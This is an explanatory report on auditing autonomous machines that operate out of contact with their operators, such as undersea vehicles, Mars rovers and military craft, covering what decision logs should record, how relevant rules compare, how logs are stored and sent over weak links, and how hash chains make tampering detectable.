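# Auditing and explaining AI systems that act out of human reach: undersea, in space and in remote military operations

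## Machines that act out of reach of their operators

An autonomous system is a machine that uses sensors and software to choose some of its own actions, without a person directing each step. People can watch most of these machines and step in, but they often cannot do so with undersea vehicles, planetary rovers, or military craft cut off by jamming or radio silence. Operators set limits before such a machine leaves and read its records afterwards, but they cannot correct its decisions in time to affect the outcome. Auditing the system means checking, from the evidence it leaves behind, whether it kept to its limits. Explaining it means finding out why it acted as it did, which is often harder.

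### Three ways to lose contact

Seawater absorbs radio waves because it conducts electricity. A Wi-Fi signal disappears within about 10 centimetres, according to Hydro International's *Underwater Communications and the Level of Autonomy of AUVs*, an introductory article on autonomous underwater vehicles. Radio at a much lower frequency, about 10 kilohertz, reaches a few metres, and blue-green light reaches no more than about 100 metres, according to *Underwater acoustic communications* (Li, Chitre and Stojanovic, 2025). Longer links therefore rely on sound, which can travel tens or even hundreds of kilometres but carries very little data. Li and colleagues give a rate of a few kilobits per second over 10 kilometres, and Hydro International gives a few hundred bits per second over tens of kilometres. Manufacturers list similar rates. LinkQuest's *UWM1000 Specifications* gives 7,000 bits per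 second over a working range of 350 metres, and Sonardyne's *Modem 6 (subsea)* gives up to 9,000.

The data rate falls with distance because water absorbs high frequencies more strongly than low ones, so the usable band narrows from about 10 kilohertz on a 10-kilometre link to about 1 kilohertz at 100 kilometres. Sound travels through water at about 1,500 metres per second, so a signal takes nearly seven seconds to cover 10 kilometres. Echoes from the surface and the seabed smear the signal, and layers of water at different temperatures bend it away from some places, so a vehicle can lose contact well inside its modem's nominal range. In practice, the vehicle can send its position, its system status and a short list of what it has detected. The sonar images behind those detections stay in its memory until someone recovers the vehicle.

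In space, distance delays communication. A radio signal takes about 3 minutes to reach Mars when the planets are closest (New Space Economy calculates 3 minutes 2 seconds for 54.6 million kilometres) and about 22 minutes when they are farthest apart. *Communication Delays, Disruptions, and Blackouts for Crewed Mars Missions*, by McBrayer, Chai and Judd, gives the same maximum, while ESA's *Spacecraft event time vs. Earth receive time* gives a range of about 4 to 24 minutes. A round trip takes twice as long. About every 26 months, the Sun also passes between the two planets, and its charged particles garble the signal. How long this lasts depends on how near the Sun a given radio band can work. McBrayer and colleagues assumed that signals would be disrupted within 2 degrees of the Sun and calculated an average of 12 days for the conjunctions from 2034 to 2049. At 3 degrees, the limit adopted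 by the Mars Reconnaissance Orbiter's operators, the average is nearly 20 days.

A jammer drowns out the operator's signal at the machine's receiver, so its effect depends on the relative strength of the two signals. In open air, a radio signal weakens with the square of distance. If a jammer is ten times closer to the machine than the operator is and transmits at the same power, its signal arrives a hundred times stronger. Directional antennas and frequency-hopping radios offset some of this advantage, but the adversary can transmit with more power. Commanders may also cut the link themselves. *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies in the Maritime Environment* (2015), from the United Nations' disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), distinguishes between whether communication is possible and whether anyone wants it. A silent vehicle is harder to find, jam or take over,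 but nobody can update or monitor it. UNIDIR regards this as a paradox, because the feature that makes such machines most useful to a navy is also the one that ought to worry people most.

### What three present-day machines decide alone

NASA's Perseverance rover, on Mars since February 2021, is the best documented of the three. Engineers at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) plan each day's work, but the rover drives itself. JPL's *NASA's Perseverance Mars Rover Ready to Roll for Miles in Years Ahead* (2025) describes how its navigation software checks the ground up to 15 metres ahead and picks a path around rocks and sand, staying within "keep-in" areas and avoiding "keep-out" areas that people have marked. A second program, the Onboard Planner, has controlled the rover's schedule since October 2023. Chien (2026), who co-heads JPL's artificial intelligence group, reports in *Trusted AI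 on Mars* that it revises the schedule 16 times a day on average. Events that trigger a revision include a wake-up, a failed activity, and an activity that ends earlier or later than planned (JPL slide deck, 2025). A third program, AEGIS, selects rocks for the rover's SuperCam instrument to examine, according to Universe Today's *NASA's Techno-Wizardry Grants The Perseverance Rover Greater Autonomy*.

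Since February 2026 the Perseverance rover has also been able to work out its position without human help. Before then, its estimate could drift by up to 35 metres on a long drive, so it sometimes stopped early and waited a day or more for people to tell it where it was. It now matches its own panoramas against orbital maps and locates itself to within about 25 centimetres, according to JPL's *NASA's Perseverance Now Autonomously Pinpoints Its Location on Mars* (2026). The rover can drive farther because people no longer have to check its position.

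People still choose the rover's destination and which ground is forbidden. In December 2025, a generative AI model picked the waypoints (the points that mark out a route) for some of the rover's drives. This was a smaller change than it may seem, because the model ran on Earth and engineers tested the drive commands on a virtual copy of the rover before sending them, according to JPL's *NASA's Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026).

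Survey companies and navies use Kongsberg's HUGIN, an underwater vehicle, to map the seabed and hunt for mines. People plot its survey lines in advance. The vehicle then keeps itself on those lines and adjusts its height above the bottom so that its sonar gets a good picture. Interpreting the picture and changing the plan accordingly is a bigger step. A Hydro International article with references up to 2015 describes this as something such vehicles should be able to do, but that was still being researched and was not yet routine.

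One military example is Sea Hunter, a crewless ship that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, commissioned to trail quiet diesel-electric submarines for months at a time. It was launched in 2016, and the US Navy has since sailed it in trials. The design called for the ship to follow collision-avoidance rules, manage its own machinery and respond to an adversary's manoeuvres. Choosing targets to attack was not among the programme's aims. UNIDIR reported these aims before the launch, so they are weaker evidence of what the ship does at sea than a log would be. UNIDIR adds that few governments publish as much about their intentions as the United States does, so comparable detail about other countries' craft is hard to find.

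### Remote control, supervision, and autonomy without a live link

Under remote control, a person chooses every movement the machine makes. This requires a fast, high-capacity link, which under water means a cable. A remotely operated vehicle is connected to its ship by an umbilical that carries power one way and data both ways. Under supervised autonomy, the machine chooses while a person watches and can veto. The link can have low capacity because it only has to carry a proposal and a yes or no, but the answer has to arrive in time. If a signal takes time *t* to travel one way and a person needs time *h* to judge, a veto reaches the machine at least 2*t* + *h* after the event. If that is too late, or if no message gets through, the machine is working autonomously without a live link.

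Signal delay limits supervision far more on Mars than under the sea. Across 10 kilometres of water, a signal takes about 13 seconds to travel there and back, and a vehicle moving at one metre per second covers 13 metres in that time. A supervisor could work with this delay if the link held and a bare list of detections was enough to judge by. Limited capacity and dropouts cause more trouble than the delay, so Hydro International seems to overstate the delay when it compares steering an undersea vehicle by remote control to steering a Mars rover. When Mars is farthest from Earth, the round trip takes 44 minutes. Perseverance averages about 93 metres an hour when it steers itself, so it would travel about 68 metres before an order to stop could arrive, and it looks only 15 metres ahead.

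The absence of a link does not by itself tell anyone how much the machine decides. Perseverance has several drive modes, and Maimone, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Roving on the Edge*, give the distance it had covered in each by December 2025:

| Drive mode | What the rover does | Distance | Share of all driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unguarded | Follows the path sent from Earth and ignores its own reading of the terrain | 9,911 m | 23.4% |
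| Guarded | Follows the path from Earth but stops at an obstacle | 257 m | 0.6% |
| Avoid-all | Finds its own way around obstacles and forbidden zones | 31,857 m | 75.3% |

The rover is equally far from help in all three modes. In the first, it makes hardly any choices about its route, and the people who drew the path are responsible if it runs onto a rock. In the last, the software chooses the path within boundaries that people drew. This difference matters to an auditor, and headline figures can hide it. Maimone and colleagues also state that over 90% of all driving has been autonomous, which is more than the share their table lists for avoid-all. The larger figure presumably includes drives on which the rover assessed the terrain but did not use the results to steer.

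### Traceability, auditability and explainability

Engineers and lawyers use "traceability", "auditability" and "explainability" loosely and often interchangeably. In this report, traceability is the ability to follow an action back to the inputs, software version, instructions and people behind it. Auditability means that an authorised outsider can use the evidence a system leaves to check its conduct against its rules. Explainability is the ability to give a person true and usable reasons why the system did one thing and not another.

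*Towards Explainable and Secure AI for Space Mission Operations* (Kotowski, Wilczyński and colleagues, 2025), from a project with the European Space Agency, defines explainability differently, as the ability to give understandable reasons for what an AI system decides. It places traceability and auditing under transparency, which it defines as openness about how people built, trained and run the system. This grouping suits software on the ground, whose makers are nearby. It is less helpful for a machine that returns with only a memory card, because knowing how a network was trained does not establish what it did on a given night. Requiring reasons to be understandable is also not enough, since a false reason can be easy to understand. Kotowski and colleagues partly acknowledge this when they ask that operators be able to verify the reasoning as well as follow it.

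In an imagined case, a patrol vehicle carries a sonar classifier, a neural network that sorts underwater sounds. The vehicle has orders to follow any contact that the classifier labels a submarine with a score above 0.85, as long as the contact stays inside a marked area of sea. One night the classifier labels a fishing boat a submarine with a score of 0.91, and the vehicle follows it for two hours.

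Suppose the record holds the raw sound, the time, the software version, the label, the score, the orders and the name of the officer who approved them. Traceability is then complete, and an outside auditor can confirm that the score was above the limit, the contact was inside the box and the vehicle was permitted to follow it. The vehicle passes the audit, although it followed the wrong ship. But the record doesn't show why the software gave the contact a score of 0.91. If the investigators run the same software on the same recording, they should get 0.91 again, which confirms the record but doesn't explain the score. The boat's engine may have hummed at a pitch close to that of a submarine in the training data, the training data may have held no boats towing nets, or noise from the vehicle's own propeller may have leaked into the recording. Each cause needs a different repair, and different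 people should have noticed it.

A log that only the manufacturer can read may let the manufacturer trace everything the machine did, but it is useless to an outside auditor. An order to "avoid civilian traffic where practicable" is also useless to an auditor, because it sets no definite limit to check the machine's actions against. A simple rule-based program may be transparent to anyone who reads its code, even though nobody recorded which version was running at the time.

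### Before departure and after return

When a machine has no live link to its operators, people can still influence it at two moments. The first is before departure, when they set its operating envelope, meaning the limits on area, time, targets and permitted actions. Perseverance's forbidden zones are one such limit, but the practice is much older than computers. The 1907 Hague Convention on submarine mines, cited by UNIDIR, required free-floating mines to disable themselves within an hour. The Mark 60 Captor, an American torpedo moored to the seabed, already held the sound signatures of its targets when its crew laid it. Nobody updated them afterwards, and the weapon attacked without human involvement.

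If operators fail to foresee a problem before they lose contact with a machine, they cannot correct it until contact resumes. UNIDIR worries about missions so long that orders change, or the war ends, while the machine lies in wait. The time between contacts therefore matters a good deal. The Perseverance rover will never return to Earth, but it sends data and receives new plans often enough that its operators can catch a recurring error within days. A vehicle that is out of contact for months may repeat the same wrong label the whole time.

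The second moment is the return of the vehicle, or only of its data, when the record matters more than it does in a supervised system. A supervisor who sees a mistake can stop it and ask about it the same afternoon, and the log backs up what that person already knows. Without a supervisor, people need the log to learn that there was a mistake and to set better limits for the next departure. Durrett interviewed Phillip Cunio of George Mason University for *Autonomy On Orbit*, an article in the magazine of the space company Kratos. Cunio wants as much traceability as possible for satellites that decide for themselves, but he expects visibility to shrink with distance from the ground. He suggests that investigators can examine what went into a decision and what came out. In the fishing-boat case, they would have both and still not know the reason. They may well have less, because an undersea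 vehicle that sinks takes its memory with it and leaves only what its modem managed to send.

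## What a decision log has to contain

A decision log is a time-ordered file to which the machine adds an entry, called a decision record, each time it makes a choice. The log can hold much of what happens between a decision's inputs and its outcome. It must also include choices to do nothing. If an undersea vehicle writes a record only when it changes course, investigators will have no record of the contacts it ignored, and those may matter most.

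### One record, field by field

In an invented case, a civilian vehicle is surveying the seabed nine days after it last surfaced. Its forward sonar picks up something 400 metres ahead, at its own depth. The vehicle cannot identify the contact and turns away to port. Its planner, the program that chooses manoeuvres, writes this record:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Time | 02:14:07, give or take 0.8 seconds; last satellite time check nine days earlier |
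| Sensor input | Pointer to forward-sonar file 914, pings 22,310 to 22,480 |
| Estimated situation | Own depth 45 m; contact 400 m ahead, give or take 25 m; fish school 0.48, moored object 0.31, other vehicle 0.21; status "unidentified" |
| Options and scores | Four manoeuvres (next table) |
| Limits checked | Stay inside the survey area; stay at least 30 m below the surface; stay at least 5 m above the seabed |
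| Versions | Planner 5.2, classifier 3.2, configuration 41 |
| Authority | Mission plan 17, with the name of the survey chief who approved it; no orders since departure |
| Action | Turn 40 degrees to port at 02:14:09 |
| Observed result | Vehicle reached the new heading and passed the contact at about 250 m; contact did not move; vehicle back on its survey line, with 18 minutes lost |

The planner gives each manoeuvre a penalty equal to the survey time lost in minutes plus 1,000 times the probability of a collision. Its designers therefore treated a one-in-a-thousand chance of a collision as being as bad as losing a minute of survey time. The planner then picks the manoeuvre with the lowest penalty that breaks no limit.

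| Manoeuvre | Chance of collision | Minutes lost | Cost | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turn to starboard | 0.4% | 10 | 14 | Leaves the survey area |
| Climb over the contact | 1.2% | 4 | 16 | Comes within 30 m of the surface |
| Turn to port | 0.4% | 18 | 22 | Breaks none |
| Hold course | 6.0% | 0 | 60 | Breaks none |

An investigator needs the time of each event to put events in order, for example to find out whether the vehicle turned before or after a nearby ship changed course. Maritime UK (2023), an industry body, includes the date and time, both from an external source, in the minimum data it suggests autonomous vessels record. A submerged vehicle has no such source, so its log also needs to state how long ago its clock was last checked and the most it could have drifted since. A clock that gains or loses at most one part in a million can be wrong by 0.8 seconds after nine days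 and by almost 8 seconds after ninety. If two vehicles' clocks can each be wrong by up to 0.8 seconds and their logs show events one second apart, an investigator cannot tell from the times alone which event came first.

If the log lacks the sensor input, nobody can check whether there was anything to detect. Sonar recordings are large, so the log holds a pointer to the file instead of a copy, and that pointer is useless once the vehicle overwrites the file.

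Recording the estimated situation lets investigators tell a mistake in perception from a mistake in choice. Without it, they might see a needless turn and not know whether the vehicle misread the sonar or read it correctly and picked a poor manoeuvre. The confidence scores matter as much as the label. The planner here treats every contact as solid unless the classifier labels it a fish school with a score of at least 0.60. The score was 0.48, so the planner treated the contact as solid and rated holding course as dangerous. At 0.60 or above, it would have put the chance of a collision at zero and the vehicle would have held course.

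Investigators need the options and their scores to establish whether the vehicle had a better manoeuvre available, and the limits to tell whether it was working within the boundaries its operators meant to set. The record must give the actual values of those limits, or the number of the file that holds them, because a note that every check passed would not show whether someone had loaded last month's survey area by mistake. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI agents in fields such as power grids and robotics, lists versioned policies among the requirements of accountability for the same reason: investigators have to know which version of the rules was in force.

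The version numbers identify the software that made the choice. Without them, an operator who finds a fault cannot tell which other vehicles share it.

The authority field records who is responsible. This is simple for a vehicle that has received no orders since it left, but harder for a ship that several control centres steer in turn. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, has a safety code for autonomous cargo ships, the *MASS Code*, which allows several masters to serve on one voyage but only one to be responsible at any given time. The master must also approve the voyage plan and any change to it before the navigation system uses it. Maritime UK's list includes which remote control centre is in charge and every handover between centres. For an undersea vehicle, the nearest equivalent is the last order received through its modem, with the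 time and the sender.

Finally, the record has to contain the action and its observed result, so that investigators can tell whether the machine carried out its decision and whether the decision worked. If the record holds only the command to turn, they cannot distinguish a jammed rudder from a bad choice. In the invented case, the result also casts doubt on the classifier, which ranked a school of fish first. The contact did not move, which fits a moored object better. Because the result comes later, the vehicle has to write the record in two parts. It should save the first part before it turns, in case it cannot write the second.

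### What investigators lose when two fields go missing

Suppose an engineer deletes the three manoeuvres that the planner rejected, to save memory. The log still records an unidentified contact, a turn to port and a set of limits. An auditor can confirm that the vehicle stayed inside its operating envelope, but can no longer see that two other manoeuvres would have taken less time and that the limits ruled both of them out. The survey chief would want to know this, because if she drew the starboard boundary for convenience, she could move it before the next departure and save eight minutes in a similar encounter.

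The trimmed record can also hide a software fault. If a bug stopped the planner from ever generating a starboard turn, the entry would look the same as if the planner had evaluated that turn and rejected it. With the full list, investigators can recompute all four costs and confirm that 22 was the lowest one permitted. Al-Refai and colleagues distinguish narratives that merely rationalise an outcome from explanations that give testable evidence of why a system acted. "The vehicle turned to avoid a collision" is only a narrative unless investigators can check it against the costs.

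A planner may compare thousands of candidate paths, and no vehicle can save them all. A reasonable compromise is to save the few best-scoring paths, along with the best one that each limit excluded. The log should also include the total number considered, so that nobody mistakes the saved paths for the complete set.

Now suppose the record includes the options again but lacks the classifier's version number. The operator's fleet carried two versions that month, 3.1 and 3.2. Given the same sonar recording, version 3.1 labels the contact a fish school with a score of 0.81, so a vehicle carrying it would have driven straight at the object. An operator who is tired of unnecessary turns and doesn't know which version caused this one might well install 3.1 across the fleet.

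Investigators may be able to work out the missing version number by running both classifiers on the saved recording and seeing which one produces 0.48. This works only if the recording survives, the operator has kept every version that might have been aboard, and only one of them produces that result. Otherwise, investigators cannot tell which vehicles carry the same classifier, whether a later release has already fixed the weakness, or which training data to examine.

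### Tracing a version back to its data, weights and configuration

A version number is useful only if somebody has kept what it refers to. For an ordinary program, that is mainly the source code. A neural network's behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers that training adjusts until the network gives the right answers on a set of examples. An investigator who wants to know why classifier 3.2 leaned towards fish has to trace the version number to the weights, the training run that produced them, and the edition of the data set used in that run. The investigator might then find that the people who labelled the examples had marked several hundred recordings of moored equipment as fish, which nothing in the vehicle's memory could have revealed.

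The log also has to record the configuration. In the invented case, the 0.60 threshold is a setting in configuration 41. If someone lowered it to 0.45, the vehicle would go straight ahead given the same classifier, weights and sonar echoes, because a score of 0.48 would now count as a fish school. Auditors who had the weights but not the settings could misidentify the cause.

The operator keeps this history, including the data sets and training files, on shore, so the vehicle's record needs only identifiers, which take up a few bytes. A system that keeps learning during its mission needs to record more, because it will have changed since it departed. Al-Refai and colleagues therefore list documented updates to a system's memory or knowledge as a requirement.

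US defence policy does not clearly require anyone to preserve this chain. Lugo and Davis (2026), in *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, reached this conclusion by taking two invented programmes through the planning phase of the Software Acquisition Pathway, the Pentagon's main route for acquiring software. One was an AI system that runs on equipment with weak or intermittent connections and combines imagery, radar and intercepted signals to recommend targets. The other, used for comparison, was a conventional flight-planning program with no machine learning. Lugo and Davis rated the official guidance on each of five concerns as explicit, partial or absent.

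Lugo and Davis rated the guidance on testing AI as explicit. They rated the guidance on data rights, lifecycle management and human oversight as only partial, and gave the same rating to traceability, which they assessed together with cybersecurity. They found the security rules fairly strong, but no planning document was clearly required to link each release to its data versions, training settings, weights, supporting software and configuration in the field. They argue that after a targeting failure, the programme's staff might therefore be unable to tell a software exploit from poisoned training data, a compromised model or an untrustworthy component from a supplier. Ordinary version control was enough to trace the flight planner's releases, but Lugo and Davis think AI needs a more detailed "bill of materials", a parts list that also covers where the data came from and how the model was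 trained.

This evidence is modest. A single analyst assigned the ratings, so nobody knows whether a second reader would have agreed. The study examined documents, not practice, and a careful programme office may keep the whole chain even if no document requires it. Lugo and Davis imagined a system in which a person makes the final decision, and they caution that their findings may apply less well to autonomous systems unlike it. Other readers can still check whether the documents contain such a requirement.

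### What civil recorders and rules require

Passenger ships and larger cargo ships already carry voyage data recorders under regulation V/20 of SOLAS, the international convention on safety at sea. The recorder stores the time, the ship's position, speed, heading and radar picture, and the sound on the bridge. When two officers discuss an approaching vessel, the microphones pick up the options they weighed and their reasons for choosing one. A ship that steers itself has no such conversation, so a conventional recorder would store its movements without the deliberation behind them.

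IMO's code for autonomous ships, which its Maritime Safety Committee adopted in May 2026, addresses this gap. The adopting resolution, in IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on its 111th session* (2026), invites governments to put the code into effect from 1 July 2026 and to apply it as far as practicable to ships under 500 gross tonnage. IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* confirms that the code is not mandatory, and the U.S. Coast Guard's *Adoption of the International Code* (2026) that it took effect on 1 July. According to Cyprus Mail's *IMO sets course for autonomous ships with first global safety code* (2026), the committee expects to set up a working group in December 2026 to plan a trial period. IMO aims to adopt a mandatory version by July 2030 and bring it into force in January 2032.

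Under the code's data-logging clause, the log should contain enough detail to restore a complete record of the ship's operations, including any automated decision-making. Operators should keep the data for at least 30 days and give it to investigators on request. The clause also extends the SOLAS recorder rule to every ship under the code, whatever its size. Elsewhere, IMO asks that software be auditable and traceable to the organisations that develop or operate it, and that all its decisions be explainable, which is hard to achieve with a neural network.

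The code does not list the fields of a decision record. The clause specifies only "appropriate detail" and does not mention confidence scores, rejected options or model versions. IMO deliberately wrote the code around goals so that it would not tie shipbuilders to one technology, and a fixed list might become outdated. But a shipowner could log each change of course with a one-line reason and claim to have met the standard, and an investigator would struggle to prove otherwise. One draft contained a separate duty to record the navigation system's movements, activities and times to the level of a voyage data recorder. In IMO's *Comments for consideration in the finalization of the MASS Code* (2026), Spain and the United Arab Emirates proposed deleting this duty, arguing that the general clause already covered it, and the adopted chapter on navigation does not contain it. Its omission probably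 matters little, since the recorder rule applies anyway, but the general clause is now the only one that covers the recording of decisions.

The code also applies only to cargo ships on the surface, and it excludes warships, naval auxiliaries and government ships on non-commercial service, so it does not cover Sea Hunter or a HUGIN underwater vehicle.

Robotics researchers have proposed more than regulators require. In 2017 Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka argued that every robot should carry an "ethical black box", modelled on an aircraft's flight recorder, to continuously log its sensor data and relevant internal states. A voyage data recorder does not log internal states, so the proposal comes close to a decision log. IEEE 7001, a voluntary standard from the engineers' association IEEE, instead sets graded levels of transparency for different groups, including users and accident investigators,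 so that a designer can state which level a system reaches for each group. A robot might therefore reach a high level for users but a low one for investigators.

The European Union's AI Act is binding law. Once its duties for high-risk systems apply, Article 12 will require these systems to be technically capable of recording events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks, monitor the product after its sale and oversee its operation. For most systems the Act, like IMO, does not specify which fields a log must contain. But logs from systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other bodily features must include the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input that produced a match and the people who verified it. This list corresponds to several fields of the survey vehicle's record and shows that legislators can specify what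 a log must contain.

The Act excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether by a public body or a private company. A vehicle that a navy also supplies for civilian surveys can therefore fall within the Act's scope, but Article 12 would apply only if the system counted as high-risk.

The closest match to a full decision record comes from a text with no legal force, the consensus published by AI developers, government institutes and academics who met in Singapore in May 2026. Under its principle of auditability for AI agents, authorised parties must be able to reconstruct and verify an agent's decisions and actions, both while it is running and afterwards. The accompanying guidance asks developers to log inputs, outputs, outcomes and each use of an outside tool, as well as the plans that the agent rejected and the influence of retrieved information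 on its decisions. It was written with software agents in mind, which usually run on networks that their operators can inspect at any time. Authorised parties cannot audit a vehicle while it is out of contact, and they can audit it afterwards only if they receive its log.

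## Storing, protecting and sending the log

A vehicle out of contact can record far more than it can send home. For example, an undersea vehicle might record 1 megabyte of data a second for 30 days, and also write a 500-byte decision record every 30 seconds. Its acoustic link might carry 1 kilobit a second and be open for ten minutes a day. These figures are assumed, though the link speed is if anything slightly below what Li and colleagues give for a distance of 10 kilometres.

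| Assumed vehicle | Per day | Over 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| Data recorded | 86.4 gigabytes | 2.6 terabytes |
| Data the link can carry | 75 kilobytes | 2.25 megabytes |
| Decision records written | 2,880 (1.44 megabytes) | 86,400 (43 megabytes) |
| Decision records the link can carry | 150 | 4,500 |

The link can carry about one part in a million of what the vehicle records, so sending the whole month's data would take about 95,000 years. The decision records are much smaller, and the vehicle can easily store them all, but it can send only about one in nineteen. Sending all of them would require the link for more than three hours a day.

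Real links can be much slower. *CAPTURE*, by Murphy, Walls and colleagues, describes a system for sending pictures up from underwater vehicles, tested in 2010 near the Pacific island of Rota. The modem's maximum burst rates ranged from 520 to 5,400 bits a second, but over 3.75 hours the vehicle averaged about 35 bits a second, largely because of lost packets and the scheduling of transmissions. The ship was never more than 600 metres away. At that average rate, a vehicle could send five decision records in ten minutes.

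Spacecraft have the same problem. Seven weeks after New Horizons flew past Pluto in July 2015, 95% of its data was still on board, and its link typically ran at 1 to 4 kilobits a second (NASA, 2015). The craft took about 15 months to return just over 50 gigabits (*Spacecraft sends back last bit of data from 2015 Pluto flyby*, 2016). The assumed undersea vehicle would record the same amount in under two hours.

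### Choosing what to keep

Some machines can store all their data. Murphy and colleagues treat an underwater vehicle's storage as nearly infinite compared with its acoustic link, and 2.6 terabytes fits on an ordinary disk. Designers have to choose what to keep when a mission lasts many months, when the sensors produce much more data, or when the memory has to withstand radiation. Suppose the designers of the assumed vehicle have only 500 gigabytes of storage.

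The simplest solution is a ring buffer, a fixed block of memory in which the newest data overwrites the oldest. In this case it would hold the last 5.8 days. That suits an investigator who wants to know what happened just before a vehicle failed. But if the vehicle hit something on day nine and returned on day 30, the sonar recording of the collision would have been overwritten.

Designers can also save data around particular events. The vehicle keeps the last few minutes of data in a small ring buffer. When there is an alarm, a sharp turn or an unidentified contact, it copies the two minutes before and the three minutes after into permanent memory. At 300 megabytes per clip, twenty clips a day would take up 180 gigabytes in a month, about 7% of the sensors' total output.

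A trigger misses any fault that develops too slowly to set it off. Suppose an alarm sounds when the vehicle's two compasses disagree by 2 degrees, and one of them drifts by 0.05 degrees a day. After 30 days it is off by 1.5 degrees, enough to put the vehicle about 260 metres to one side by the end of a 10-kilometre survey line. The alarm has not sounded, so the vehicle has saved no clips. A trigger also fails when the software gives a high score to a wrong answer. Version 3.1 of the classifier in the earlier example gave a solid object a score of 0.81 as a school of fish, so a trigger for unidentified contacts would not have fired. One remedy is to save short samples on a fixed schedule, regardless of the software's output. Ten seconds an hour adds up to only 7.2 gigabytes in a month, and would show the two compasses drifting apart.

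Designers can combine these methods by giving each kind of data its own share of the memory and its own rule for deletion:

| Kind of data | Space | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Decision records, orders received, changes of mode, faults | Under 1 GB | Never overwrite |
| Scheduled samples | 7 GB | Never overwrite |
| Clips around triggers | 180 GB | Overwrite the oldest only when this share is full |
| All other sensor data | About 312 GB | Ring buffer holding the last 3.6 days |

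The Aerospace Corporation, an American non-profit, recommends this approach in SPARTA, its public catalogue of attacks on spacecraft and defences against them. SPARTA includes a sample requirement for tiered retention, with overwrite protection for valuable categories such as mode changes and command outcomes. The spacecraft should also report how full its memory is and which records it is keeping, and operators should be able to change the priorities for different phases of a mission. Without these reports, an auditor can't tell a gap left by routine overwriting from one left by someone hiding something.

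Other sample requirements, in SPARTA's *Not knowing that you were attacked, or attack was attempted*, call for enough storage to hold a week of audit records, with alerts when it is 95%, 99% and 100% full. A week would be far too short for the assumed vehicle. Another requirement calls for an onboard "black box" for investigating cyber attacks, and SPARTA suggests that 30 days of data may be enough. These are templates for mission planners to fill in, so they are evidence of what specialists recommend, not of what spacecraft now carry.

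### Choosing what to send

People often receive very little data during a mission. *Progressively Communicating Rich Telemetry from Autonomous Underwater Vehicles via Relays* (Murphy, 2012) describes "heartbeat" status messages, with little else until the vehicle is recovered.

The assumed vehicle has room to send 150 decision records a day. It could rank its decisions and send the most important, such as those that came close to a limit or in which two manoeuvres scored almost the same, but people on shore would then see only the problems that the software could recognise. Designers can reduce this bias by reserving some of the records for decisions picked at random. If they reserve 30, a fault that affects one decision in a hundred has about a 26% chance of appearing in the random sample on any one day and about a 95% chance over ten days, though someone must still notice it there.

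The vehicle could instead send a 25-byte summary of every decision, with the time, the action, the contact's label and score, and a code for any limit that ruled out a manoeuvre. All 2,880 summaries would use 72 kilobytes, almost all of the day's link capacity, leaving room for operators to request only about six full records. The operators would know about every decision, but the summaries would not include the costs of the rejected manoeuvres.

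Murphy and colleagues designed their system around this trade-off between coverage and detail. The vehicle sends a rough preview of each picture, and the operator can request more data to sharpen any that look interesting. Each addition builds on the data already received, so none is wasted. In a 2011 trial, the operator looked at six previews of 2,047 bytes each and asked for a better version of the fourth. The vehicle sent more data for that picture until the operator had 5,529 bytes of it.

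The 2010 trial shows how much the rule for selecting pictures matters. The camera took a photograph every five seconds, a rate that would produce about 2,700 in the time the vehicle took to send 15. The vehicle sent the most recent picture it had compressed, and four of the 15 were completely black because the camera had taken them on the way down or up. A brightness check might have saved those four transmissions. For a decision log, a similar check could drop repeated records of the same contact, as long as the vehicle also sent a count of the records dropped.

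Compressed summaries can also mislead. The New Horizons team had planned to spend two months returning a compressed version of the Pluto data, then send everything again uncompressed. After the lead scientist, Alan Stern, saw bad compression artefacts in the first pictures, he decided to go straight to the full data set, according to The Planetary Society's *Pretty Pictures*. A compressed sonar image could lose a faint contact or contain a mark that looks like one. The system therefore has to keep the original in memory until people have checked the copy they received. The New Horizons team planned to erase the craft's two recorders only after a final review of the data, according to AmericaSpace's *New Horizons Finishes Returning Pluto Data to Earth* (2016).

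Another way to save capacity is to send only unexpected measurements. In *Compressed Underwater Acoustic Communications for Dynamic Interaction with Underwater Vehicles* (2019), the vehicle and its control centre run the same prediction, and neither transmits while the measurements match it. However, a broken modem or a lost vehicle would also cause silence. A short message at fixed times would remove most of this ambiguity.

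A covert vehicle may not be able to send even that, because sound spreads through the sea to anyone within range. Murphy and colleagues made use of this by letting other vehicles overhear messages and pass them on, but an adversary can also detect the sound, even if the message is encrypted. A covert vehicle may therefore have to send nothing for the whole mission, in which case investigators will have its log only if someone recovers the memory.

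### Sealing the log with a hash chain

An adversary who captures the vehicle, or an operator who wants to hide a mistake, might alter the log before an auditor sees it. Tamper-evident logging can make such changes detectable, but it cannot prevent them.

The basic tool is a hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short fingerprint. The common SHA-256 function produces a 32-byte fingerprint. Anyone who runs the same function on the same file gets the same fingerprint, but changing a single character produces a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to recover a file from its fingerprint, or to find two files with the same fingerprint.

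In a hash chain, the vehicle computes each record's fingerprint from the record and the previous fingerprint. The fingerprint of record 57 therefore depends on all 57 records. If someone changes record 12, every fingerprint from the twelfth onwards stops matching. However, a captor who understands the method can change the record without being detected by recalculating those fingerprints.

Schneier and Kelsey, in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, addressed this problem with a secret key that keeps changing. Before departure, the vehicle and a trusted computer on shore agree on a starting key, *A*₀. When the vehicle writes record 57, it takes three steps:

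1. It computes the fingerprint *Y*₅₇ = hash(*Y*₅₆, record 57).
2. It computes a tag *Z*₅₇ from *Y*₅₇ and the current key *A*₅₇. Nobody can produce the right tag without the key.
3. It computes the next key, *A*₅₈ = hash(*A*₅₇), and permanently erases *A*₅₇.

A captor who seizes the vehicle at this point finds *A*₅₈. Because the hash function is one-way, the captor cannot recover *A*₅₇ or any earlier key, so cannot produce a valid tag for an altered version of record 57 or any earlier record. The computer on shore still has *A*₀, so it can compute every key and check every tag. Cryptographers call this property forward integrity. The protection depends on the vehicle erasing its old keys and on how often it changes them. *EmLog* (2017) describes a similar scheme, by Bellare and Yee, that changes the key at fixed intervals instead of after every record. Under that scheme, a captor who arrives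 partway through an interval could forge any record made since the last key change.

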